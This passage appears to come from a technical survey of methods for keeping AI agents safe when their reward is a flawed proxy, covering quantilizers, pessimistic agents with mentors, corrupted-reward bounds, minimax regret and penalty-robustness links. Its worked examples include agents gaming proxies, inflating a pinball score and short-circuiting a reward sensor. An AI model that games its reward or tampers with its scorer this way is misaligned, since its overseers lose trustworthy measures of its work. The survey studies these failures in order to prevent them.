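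The test domain, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps contain 5% lava. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour on the training map, so the designer's reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

At this point, uncertainty doesn't make an agent that maximizes expected reward more cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with a distribution over rewards is equivalent to planning with their mean. Suppose a robot thinks crossing a cell of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and that a detour costs 1. The mean value of the lava is 0, so the robot drives through it. They therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from its distribution. The robot then takes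 the detour, because −1 is better than −10.

Robots that planned this way entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the written reward literally. They also did better in a test of reward hacking, where lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on another. The robots were uncertain which sensor the reward depended on, so they headed for the target that matched on both. In a harder version, they received only 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava, and still avoided it. All the methods did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

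Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which candidate is worst, though it makes no difference to an agent that maximizes the mean. The team compared three reference points, and the best was the behaviour that the written reward produced in training. A robot with this reference falls back on familiar behaviour when it is unsure, much as it would if it were penalized for leaving b.

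The designers could have got the same detour by giving the robot a better prior. If it thought lava equally likely to be worth −10 or 0, the mean would be −5, and it would avoid lava under ordinary maximization. The worst-case rule has the same effect as assuming that unfamiliar things are usually bad, and it treats everything unfamiliar this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. Other limits they list are that rewards must be linear in the chosen features, that the model of designers' mistakes is simple, and that the prior must give weight to something close to the true reward.

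Two later papers extended the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a different reward for each environment, then combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about the true one. It reports that this reduced designers' work and improved performance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about how designers choose a proxy but allows the true reward to take any form, as long as the agent can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible rewards.

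### Acting on the worst of the probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove results about a pessimistic Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power. The agent has a prior over world-models that predict observations and rewards from the whole history of its actions. At every step it ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. At β = 0.95, for example, the models it ignores hold less than 5% of the posterior probability.

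Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy the designers trust. The agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter show that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls to zero.

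Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent's first interference with its own scorer. For each E there is a model identical to the true one, except that all rewards are zero forever once E happens. Until then, both models predict everything equally well, so no evidence can favour one over the other, and the ratio c of their probabilities never changes. As long as β is high enough for the agent to keep the doomsday model, any plan that causes E at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or defers to the mentor. If w is the prior probability of the true model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

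1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

The designers don't have to describe E or even recognize it, but they need a very high β. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control could raise w considerably. An agent that maximized expected reward over just these two models would give the doomsday model so little weight that it would cause E for a gain of slightly more than 0.1%.

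This kind of pessimism does not necessarily keep the agent near the base distribution. In one of the paper's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor flips a fair coin. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. As β approaches 1, however, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program within the model class's limits can identify such actions. The agent can therefore change how often it takes familiar actions but tends to avoid unfamiliar ones, including beneficial ones, because the theorem does not distinguish them from harmful ones.

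These results are about the reward the agent observes. If that reward is a flawed proxy, matching the mentor's reward doesn't mean matching the mentor's true value, and the theorem doesn't protect against an exploit that the mentor has already used.

The guarantees also assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by letting the agent consider every world-model that a computer program could approximate, but then nobody knows a practical way to calculate the agent's beliefs. They hope tractable approximations will keep the guarantees, at least in practice. However, an approximate agent would again consider only a limited set of models, and a doomsday model would protect it only if the set included that model.

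## Worst-case and regret arguments for limited optimization

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs a prior over every world it might be in, whereas Jessica Taylor's argument for the quantilizer works without a prior over rewards. The designers need only be confident that the proxy's overestimate c is never negative and that it averages at most some number k when actions are drawn from b.

MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose U leaves out the harm of causing a crash. Human traders seldom cause crashes, so the average harm under b is small even though the reward omits it. In Carey's description of the requirement, the designers have to teach by demonstration any required behaviour that they leave out of the reward.

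### The quantilizer guarantee

Let p be any rule that only takes actions b sometimes takes, and let R be the largest value of p(a)/b(a). Then

E_p[c] = Σ b(a)·(p(a)/b(a))·c(a) ≤ R·Σ b(a)·c(a) ≤ R·k.

The true value of p is therefore at least E_p[U] − R·k. No better bound is possible, because c might be zero except at the action a with the largest ratio p(a)/b(a), where it equals k/b(a). This c averages k under b and R·k under p. If p gives any probability to an action that b never takes, it has no guarantee, since c could be arbitrarily large there without changing the average under b.

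For a given R, p can't give any action a probability above R·b(a). Expected U is highest when p fills actions up to this cap, starting with the highest-scoring, as the q-quantilizer with q = 1/R does. Any other rule with the same R has the same loss bound and no higher expected U, so some quantilizer always has the best guarantee.

The table applies this to the four-action example for three values of k.

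| Rule | Expected U | Largest p/b | Guarantee, k = 0.02 | Guarantee, k = 0.1 | Guarantee, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution b | 0.74 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 1.48 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| Gibbs rule, τ = 2 | 1.60 | 11.7 | 1.36 | 0.42 | −4.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight ½ | 1.61 | 6.3 | 1.49 | 0.99 | −1.52 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 2.20 | 5 | 2.10 | 1.70 | −0.30 |
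| Plain maximization | 6 | 100 | 4.00 | −4.00 | −44.00 |

At k = 0.1, the 0.2-quantilizer has the best guarantee of any rule. The Gibbs rule does badly because it multiplies the probability of D by nearly 12 for a modest gain in U. Changing τ hardly helps, since the best Gibbs guarantee is about 0.68, at a τ of about 5.5, and imitating b guarantees 0.64.

The best q changes in steps as k increases. Plain maximization has the best guarantee when k is below 0.04, the 0.2-quantilizer when k is between 0.04 and 0.24, and the 0.5-quantilizer when k is between 0.24 and 0.74. Above 0.74, no rule guarantees a positive value, because the average U under b is 0.74 and the designers can't rule out that c equals U for every action, which would make every action worth nothing.

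These steps make the rule sensitive to k, which the designers have to guess. At k = 0.03 the agent should take D every time, and at k = 0.05 it should take D one time in twenty.

The guarantee does explain why an agent might split its choice between C and D, which no single set of beliefs about V could do. Suppose k = 0.1. An agent that always takes C is exposed to the case in which the proxy overrates C by 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and it guarantees only 1.47. An agent that always takes D guarantees −4. The 0.2-quantilizer gets 1.7 if the whole error is on C, because its occasional D then pays 6, and it also gets 1.7 if the whole error is on D. (An expected-value maximizer who gave 57% to the error on C and 43% to the error on D would be indifferent between C and D, a connection that a later section takes up.)

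With four actions the gain from splitting is small, 1.7 against 1.47, but it can be much larger with many actions. In a continuous space, b gives each individual action a probability of zero, so a rule that settles on one action has no guarantee. Carey points out that such rules include the common methods that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy reward and a reward for imitation.

### Which errors favour a quantilizer

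Carey's paper and his essay *When to use quantilization* examine what happens when the designers can't assume c ≥ 0.

Suppose the proxy may also underrate an action by up to m. Then c + m is never negative and averages at most k + m, and the same proof gives a guarantee of E_p[U] − R·(k + m) + m. With k = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the 0.2-quantilizer's guarantee drops from 1.7 to 0.9, and the 0.5-quantilizer now has the best guarantee, 1.08. The guarantee weakens because k limits only the average error, so a proxy that badly underrates some common actions can badly overrate others. If there is no limit on m, every rule other than b can lose any amount.

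Suppose instead that the proxy can underrate actions without limit but never overrates one by more than 3. Plain maximization then guarantees 6 − 3 = 3, and imitating b guarantees 0.64. Carey proves that in this setting either the maximizer or the imitator always has the best guarantee, never a quantilizer between them. So Taylor's argument is strongest when a rare action may be catastrophically overrated and no action is much better than its score.

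According to *When to use quantilization*, an agent's actions can in general bring astronomical benefits as well as astronomical harms. Carey therefore considers only imitation theoretically safe for a fully general autonomous task. A narrower task might suit a quantilizer if doing slightly better than a human demonstrator is enough, the reward and the demonstrations together contain everything important, the agent doesn't make unseen large benefits rarer, and U rises steeply enough to make leaving b worthwhile. Carey thinks it is still unclear whether any important task meets these conditions.

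Carey's experiments don't settle the question. He trained agents on flawed proxies in three simulated tasks, rewarding them for moving right instead of finishing a car course quickly, for leaning forward instead of hopping forward, and for a pinball score they could inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizers gamed all three proxies and got low true reward, and the quantilizers did better. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the hopping task, did substantially better than an agent that imitated the human demonstrations. In the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. One explanation Carey offers is that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer and learns b from a limited sample. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks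 is stronger than the reported results support.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) bounds an agent's regret, rather than its value, relative to an agent that knows the true rewards. The agent moves between states with true rewards from 0 to 1, but in some states it observes a corrupted reward. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

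"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first shows that no policy can guarantee low regret without an assumption about the corruption. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. Any policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to one per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

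Everitt and colleagues then assume that at most m of n states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states has a true reward below δ. Even so, an agent that maximizes its expected true reward can have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, close to the maximum. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one it considers best. If it has no way to check that state, there is a possible world with identical observations in which the state has the lowest reward of all. This result applies only to the worst case. The agent may well consider that world improbable, and on average over its own beliefs it does as well as any agent can.

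Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)·n states pass this threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ·(1 − m/((1 − δ)·n)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/n), where the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))². If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.968, at least 32 states pass it, and the regret is at most about 0.06. If one state in ten is corrupt, the bound is 0.53, which offers little protection.

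Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, up to four good tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the rest were worth 0.1. With four good tiles, Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agent averaged 0.77 using the threshold the formula gives, δ = 0.8. With a single good tile, which breaks the assumption that high rewards are common, the same agent averaged only 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised its average to 0.38.

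It also matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a true reward of almost 1, and many other actions all lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A softmax rule, which favours actions with high estimated value, ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time, while an agent that randomizes over high-scoring states chooses each state half the time. In Taylor's terms, a base distribution that is uniform over actions would already lead to the corrupt state most of the time, and k would be close to 1.

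Everitt and colleagues recommend quantilizing only for agents that can't cross-check their rewards. An agent can find the true reward if it can learn each state's reward from a state known to be sound, or by majority vote from more than 2m different states. The regret per step of an agent that maximizes expected true reward then falls to zero. Such cross-checks could come from stories about other states or from a supervisor's careful evaluations in the laboratory.

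### When randomizing protects the agent

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd for randomness to improve the worst case, and compare it to the sorting algorithm Quicksort. Quicksort is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on certain others, so programmers often shuffle a list before sorting it. Randomizing helps because the states an optimizer chooses tend to be the corrupt ones, and it would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

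The protection depends on the assumption in Taylor's proof that the worst c may vary with the agent's probabilities but not with the action it draws. If an opponent could see the draw first and then put the whole error on that action, each action would be worth U(a) − k/b(a). At k = 0.1, this gives −0.2 for A, 0.67 for B, 1.47 for C and −4 for D, so the agent should always take C. The 0.2-quantilizer would average 1.2 because it sometimes draws D.

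A fixed bug in a scorer doesn't depend on the draw, so the quantilizer's randomness does help in the worst case for such errors. But a fixed bug isn't chosen to do the most damage either. The designers expect it where the agent is most exposed because searching for high scores finds bugs, which is a reason to suspect D in particular. Someone who suspects D strongly enough should take C every time, and there is little reason to guard equally against all the error being on C, as the guarantee does.

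### Where the bound stops holding

The bound also requires that c stay the same while the agent acts. Everitt and colleagues leave open the case in which the agent's behaviour changes the corruption. If an agent gets better at fooling its raters as it practises, c is larger after training than when the designers estimated k, even for the actions b usually takes. Other people can adapt too. A reply in the discussion of *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that hires a teacher at random from those whose pupils exceed a certain test score. This works if the pool contains a fixed amount of faked performance. If teachers know about the rule and all of them exploit the test as far as they can, k has no limit.

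Rare disasters under b are a different problem, because k includes them but the designers may never see them. Suppose one base action in 100,000 causes a hidden loss of 10,000. This alone adds 0.1 to k, as much as the whole error in the worked example. A sample of 10,000 base actions would contain no such disaster about 90% of the time. Designers who then estimated k as 0 would conclude that the agent should maximize U. Even with the right k, the 0.2-quantilizer may cause the disaster up to five times as often as b does, because it only limits how much the risk can grow.

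Repeated decisions weaken the bound most. If each decision has its own hidden cost, which depends only on the action taken then, T separate quantilized decisions lose at most T·k/q, or 1/q times what b could lose. But some costs depend on the combination of actions. An agent that writes a program one word at a time might choose only words that are common under b and still produce a program that b would almost never write. Each decision by a 0.2-quantilizer can make an action up to five times as likely as it is under b, and these ratios multiply, so ten decisions can make a sequence up to 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, times as likely.

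The designers can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once over whole sequences, but they give up most of the benefit. In the four-action example, ten actions drawn from b have a total expected U of 7.4. Ten separate 0.2-quantilizers raise this to 22, while a single 0.2-quantilizer over sequences of ten actions, which has a ratio of 5, reaches only about 12.

Everitt and colleagues ran into a related problem when they extended their agent to tasks where it can't stay in one state. Sampling from the policies with the highest observed reward doesn't help if they all collect that reward in the same corrupt state, so their general agent samples from policies that earn their reward in different states. They regard this agent as a theoretical device because it has to estimate the value of every policy first.

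### Maximin and minimax regret

All the guarantees in Taylor's setting use the maximin criterion, which ranks rules by their worst-case payoff. The corrupted-reward bounds use minimax regret, which ranks rules by their worst-case shortfall from the best action in hindsight. In a smaller example that separates the two criteria, the action Safe has a payoff of 1, while Risky has a payoff of 3 if the proxy is right about it and −1 if the proxy is wrong.

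| Choice | Payoff if right | Payoff if wrong | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Risky | 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Half and half | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin picks Safe, and would do so even if Risky's payoff were a million when the proxy is right. Minimax regret takes Risky with probability G/(G + L), where G is Risky's gain over Safe when the proxy is right and L is its loss relative to Safe when the proxy is wrong. In this example, that probability is one half. A Bayesian who gives the proxy a probability π of being right values Risky at 4π − 1, and so takes Risky if π is above one half and Safe if it is below. For this Bayesian, taking Risky half the time has a lower expected value than the better action unless π is exactly one half.

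The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in public policy, where a planner has to choose between two treatments for people who look alike in the data. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) argues that a decision with a small maximum regret is close to optimal in every possible state of the world. A planner who follows this criterion gives some people one treatment and the rest the other, so some people get the worse treatment, whichever it is, but not everyone does. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) concludes that whenever the best policy is ambiguous, the minimax-regret allocation is fractional, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

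This gives only limited support to soft optimization, because the planner can split a population between the options. Treating half the population with each option guarantees a middling result, whereas an agent that flips a coin over a single decision gets 3, 1 or −1, and the coin improves only its average result. Manski compares the planner to an investor who diversifies. A sufficiently risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would also diversify, without any appeal to regret, but no amount of risk aversion gives it a reason to flip a coin between Safe and Risky. The analogy fits better for an agent that makes the same choice many times, as long as each choice is small compared with the total.

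Minimax regret can also lead to much stronger optimization than maximin. In the four-action example with k = 0.1, suppose the agent takes D with probability x and C otherwise. If D is sound and the error is all on C, the agent loses 4.53 whenever it takes C, so its regret is 4.53·(1 − x). If the error is all on D, it loses 6 whenever it takes D, so its regret is 6x. The maximum regret is smallest where these are equal, at x = 0.43. The result is still a quantilizer, but with q = 0.023 instead of 0.2, and its guaranteed value is −0.58. So people who agree on U, b and k can still take D with probability 0.05 or 0.43, depending only on whether they use maximin or minimax regret.

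Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent can choose a third action besides Safe and Risky, which pays −10 if the proxy is right and 5 if it is wrong. The minimax-regret rule then assigns probability 0.13 to this action, 0.87 to Safe and 0 to Risky. Adding the third action rules out Risky, even though the agent will seldom take the new action and Risky's payoffs haven't changed. Adding an option can't change how an expected-value maximizer ranks the existing ones.

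*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies the case in which no amount of data will reveal which option is better. For instance, a country considering a policy that other countries have tried may know only that its own result can't differ from theirs by more than some multiple of how different the countries are. This resembles the position of designers who have measured V for familiar actions and must guess about unfamiliar ones. The paper shows that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data. Taylor's rule avoids this when k is small, but in the example it also imitates b once k is above 0.74.

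Montiel Olea and colleagues find a different problem with minimax regret. When the uncertainty is severe enough, infinitely many rules are optimal, and these can give quite different recommendations for the same data. All of them randomize for some data. Because governments often find it hard to randomize a policy, Montiel Olea and colleagues choose the rule that randomizes least. In the example of the country, this rule randomizes only when the estimated range for the policy's effect includes both gains and losses. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives a separate justification for fractional rules, for planners who judge a rule by a nonlinear function of regret rather than by average regret.

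The case for randomizing is weaker when enough data would reveal the better option. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that rules that randomize are then inadmissible, meaning that some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. In their own setting, every rule is admissible, even strange ones. So randomizing is defensible when the data can't answer the question, but designers who could get more ratings of D should get them first.

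Researchers have also used minimax regret to train agents. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough in training, a policy that heads for the corner can be almost optimal on average and still fail after deployment. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum can't fail this way, because it would have high regret in any maze where it ignored the cheese. Its average reward is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

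Maximin training lacks this protection when some mazes are unsolvable. If the cheese is walled off in one maze, every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, so maximin ranks them all equally. Every policy also has zero regret in that maze, so it doesn't affect which policy minimizes maximum regret.

In the experiments, ordinary training on randomly sampled mazes needed the cheese to be out of the corner in about 10% of them for the mouse to learn the right goal. Methods that favoured high-regret mazes needed 1% or less. These methods were less reliable in a harder task with keys and chests. One did worse than ordinary training there because its estimates of the available reward, and therefore of each level's regret, were inaccurate.

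The agent in this work has no base distribution, and nothing limits how hard it optimizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward signal is reliable in the rare mazes where the two goals differ. The mouse learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the reward itself were wrong in those mazes, as it is for an action like D that exploits its scorer, training on them would teach the agent the exploit.

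## Penalties as protection against a set of possible rewards

Taylor's argument starts from an assumption about the proxy's errors and derives a limit on how far the agent may move from b. One can also start from almost any penalty on leaving b and work out which errors it protects against, and so what designers would have to believe about the proxy for that penalty to suit them.

### From a penalty to a set of errors

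Let Ω(p) be a convex penalty on the agent's distribution p, such as τ·KL(p‖b). For each possible pattern of overestimates c, let Ω*(c) be the largest value of E_p[c] − Ω(p) over all distributions p. Mathematicians call Ω* the convex conjugate of Ω. It follows from the definition that E_p[c] ≤ Ω(p) + Ω*(c) for every p and every c. For any well-behaved convex penalty, some choice of c brings the two sides as close together as one likes, so

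E_p[U] − Ω(p) = min over c of { E_p[U − c] + Ω*(c) }.

Since U − c is the true value V, the penalized score is the minimum of the agent's expected true value plus Ω*(c) when an opponent chooses the proxy's errors c. Adding a constant to every action's c lowers the expected value and raises Ω*(c) by the same amount. The minimum therefore stays the same if we drop Ω*(c) from the sum and allow the opponent only errors with Ω*(c) ≤ 0. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the result in this form. The agent's expected value is at least its penalized score under every reward U − c that these errors allow.

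### The exponential-moment bound

For the KL penalty, the set has a simple description. The identity that produced the Gibbs rule holds for any function of the action, so it holds with c in place of U:

E_p[c] − τ·KL(p‖b) = τ·log E_b[exp(c/τ)] − τ·KL(p‖g),

where g(a) is now proportional to b(a)·exp(c(a)/τ). The last term is never positive, which gives

E_p[c] ≤ τ·KL(p‖b) + τ·log E_b[exp(c/τ)].

Write M for the final term. Then

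E_p[V] ≥ E_p[U] − τ·KL(p‖b) − M.

M depends on the errors, b and τ, but not on p. The Gibbs rule maximizes the rest of the right-hand side, so it has the best guarantee of this kind whatever M is. The guarantee is useful only if M is finite and not too large, which requires the probability of large overestimates under b to fall exponentially with their size.

In the four-action example, suppose the proxy overrates D by 6, so that D is worth 0, and scores the other actions correctly. At τ = 2, M is 2·log(0.99 + 0.01·e³), or 0.35. The Gibbs rule has a penalized score of 1.08, so it guarantees an expected value of at least 0.73, and its actual expected value is 0.89. The best guarantee for any τ is 0.74, at a τ near 3, while imitating b gives 0.68. If designers knew instead that c was never negative and averaged 0.06 under b, they could use the 0.2-quantilizer and guarantee at least 1.90.

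The bound is exact when c(a) equals τ·log(p(a)/b(a)) plus any constant. For the Gibbs rule at τ = 1, with the constant set to zero, the proxy underrates A by 1.91 and B by 0.91, and overrates C by 0.09 and D by 4.09, so every action has a true value of 1.91. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee had already noted this in 2014 for a single decision. Similarly, in game theory, a player who randomizes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it mixes. The Gibbs rule thus guards most closely against an error in which all the differences between the proxy scores are spurious.

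### Which assumption goes with which penalty

The same reasoning gives a different penalty for each kind of knowledge about c. The last two columns of the table show the three bounds for the Gibbs rule at τ = 2 when the proxy overrates D by 6 or by 100 and scores everything else correctly. The proxy's actual average overestimate under this rule is 0.70 in the first case and 11.7 in the second.

| What the designers assume about c under b | Bound on E_p[c] | Rule with the best guarantee | Bound, D overrated by 6 | Bound, D overrated by 100 |
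|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative, average at most k | k times the largest p/b | Quantilizer | 0.70 | 11.7 |
| Average at most k, standard deviation at most σ | k + σ·√χ²(p‖b) | Penalty of σ·√χ² | 0.74 | 12.4 |
| τ·log E_b[exp(c/τ)] at most M | τ·KL(p‖b) + M | Gibbs rule | 0.87 | 91.3 |

The assumptions become more demanding down the table, because an error with a finite exponential moment also has a finite variance and a finite average, but not the reverse. A single rare and very large error therefore ruins the KL bound and leaves the other two nearly exact. The designers could get a bound of about 14.4 for the larger error by setting τ to 36 in the formula. But an agent that paid a penalty of 36 per unit of KL would behave almost exactly like b. (A later section examines what happens when the exponential moment is infinite.)

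None of these rules would randomize if the errors on different actions had separate limits. The condition E_b[exp(c/τ)] ≤ 1 implies that the proxy can't overrate any single action a by more than τ·log(1/b(a)), which at τ = 2 is 9.2 for D and 3.3 for C. If the designers knew only these limits, and the proxy might reach all of them at once, the best guarantee would come from the non-random rule mentioned earlier, which maximizes U(a) + τ·log b(a) and takes C every time. The Gibbs rule randomizes because the condition limits the errors on all actions jointly. If the proxy overrates D by close to the limit for D, it can't also overrate C by much. So a designer who wants randomness as well as caution needs a reason to think that the errors trade off in this way.

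### Agents that act repeatedly

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that statisticians established the link between penalties and robustness for problems such as classification and regression well before anyone did so for reinforcement learning. Several papers since 2021 have extended the link to agents that make a sequence of decisions.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove the most general result in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*. It covers any concave objective defined on occupancy measures, including an ordinary reward minus any convex penalty. The maximum of this objective equals the value of a game in which an opponent picks a replacement reward, incurs a penalty for that choice, and then lets the agent maximize that reward. They also prove that the agent's penalized policy is optimal, in the ordinary unpenalized sense, for the replacement reward.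 They find this striking because it brings penalized policies back within standard utility theory. But in the four-action example the replacement reward gives every action 1.91, so every rule is optimal for it, including the Gibbs rule. The theorem shows that the penalized policy is optimal for some reward, but not that it is the only optimal policy for that reward.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) study agents that earn a bonus for the entropy of their choices, a measure of how evenly they spread their probability. They show that if a policy gives every action some probability, its reward plus the bonus equals its worst-case reward over a set of altered rewards. The set contains the altered rewards that are not much lower than the original. To measure how much lower a reward is, they take the logarithm of Σ exp(original − altered)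 over the actions in each state, then average over the states the policy visits. In their proof, the opponent who picks the altered reward sees which states the policy visits before choosing.

They also prove a result about errors in the agent's model of its environment. Training with the bonus on a deliberately pessimistic version of the reward gives a lower bound on the original reward under a range of altered dynamics. To illustrate, they trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The robot trained without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the robot trained with it used many routes, some of which still worked. This protects against an environment that differs from training, but doesn't address whether reaching the goal was the right objective.

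Using entropy in the reward result causes a problem. With four actions and a bonus weight of 1, the errors c must satisfy the condition that exp(c) summed over the actions is at most 1. Each c then has to be negative, so the set includes only errors where the proxy is too low. It also excludes the original reward, because c = 0 gives a sum of 4. Brekelmans and colleagues trace several odd conclusions to this, including a claim by Eysenbach and Levine that a stronger bonus may make a policy less robust. To fix this, they replace entropy with the KL divergence from a uniform base distribution. The two differ by a constant, here log 4 or 1.39, so the policy stays the same. But the set now includes errors in both directions, and it grows as the penalty grows.

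*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, deriving a penalty from a set of rewards. The penalty is the largest loss that any error in the set could cause the policy. If the set contains all errors in a state whose squares sum to at most α², the penalty is α times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. If the agent's model of the environment is also uncertain, a further penalty depends on the value of the states the agent expects to reach.

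The penalty cut the time needed to evaluate a policy on a 5-by-5 grid to 0.02 seconds, from 54.8 seconds when the program searched for the worst case at each step. But a ball is defined without reference to b, so the penalty doesn't keep the agent near b. In the four-action example, the agent takes D every time for any radius up to 4, and 84% of the time at a radius of 5. As the radius grows without limit, the agent moves towards choosing all four actions equally often, which still gives D a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.01 under b.

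Derman and colleagues can also express the KL penalty as a set of rewards, but their set depends on the policy. The proxy may overrate an action by at most log(p(a)/b(a)), so the more often the agent takes D, the more the set allows the proxy to have overrated D. It is hard to see how designers could hold such a belief about a fixed scorer before they know the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues' set avoids this problem because it contains every error with E_b[exp(c/τ)] ≤ 1 in each state, whatever the agent does. It is also larger.

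The larger set forces the opponent to balance its changes. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a pill with a reward of 5 while avoiding water, which gives a reward of −1 per step. Next to the pill, the worst-case reward is lower than the original for stepping towards the pill and higher for stepping towards the water. A strong penalty makes the agent robust to large changes of this kind but lowers its guaranteed score.

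Many of the rewards in such a set rank policies identically. For example, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state, shifts the total reward of every policy by the same constant. This is called potential-based reward shaping. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a simulated opponent wastes effort moving between such equivalent rewards. They keep one reward from each equivalent family and prove that this leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, provided the shift is zero, because worst-case comparisons are sensitive to such constants.

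They also show that, for a general convex penalty, the penalized reward minus a constant is only a lower bound on the worst-case reward. The bound is exact for the entropy and KL penalties.

In their experiments with a KL penalty, removing the equivalent rewards improved the average return in all eight simulated tasks, by between 12% and 108%. In theory, the two versions solve the same problem, so this gain must come from easier training rather than a better choice of errors to guard against. The results were less encouraging when they tested altered rewards. They trained a simulated walker with an entropy bonus on rewards that sometimes favored moving backwards, and its return on the original reward was −188 with their method and −260 without it.

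### Penalties on beliefs

Economists have a separate theory of caution, in which the penalty applies to the agent's beliefs, not its choices. The two kinds of penalty are easy to confuse because both can use the KL divergence.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the axioms of maxmin expected utility. Standard theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses an agent's preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option gives the same outcome in every state of the world. They also require that an agent who is indifferent between two options never dislikes a mixture of them. Together with other standard axioms, these two conditions imply that the agent acts as if it had a set of probability distributions and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over the set.

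For example, an agent might choose between a sure 0.9 and a gamble that pays 3 or −1. If it thinks the probability of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6 and judges the gamble by its lowest expected value, 0.4·3 − 0.6·1 = 0.6, it takes the sure 0.9. An agent certain of even odds would value the gamble at 1 and take it.

The macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the fixed set with a price. Their agent has a reference belief q₀ about the state of the world but worries that q₀ is wrong, and it values an option with payoffs u at

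min over q of { E_q[u] + θ·KL(q‖q₀) }.

These are multiplier preferences, and a large θ means that the agent trusts q₀. Substituting −u for c in the KL bound gives the minimum, −θ·log E_q₀[exp(−u/θ)].

With θ = 1 and even odds under the reference belief q₀, the agent values the gamble at −log((e⁻³ + e)/2), or about −0.33. The worst-case belief gives losing a probability of 0.98. The agent therefore takes the sure 0.9, although the gamble's expected reward under q₀ is 1.

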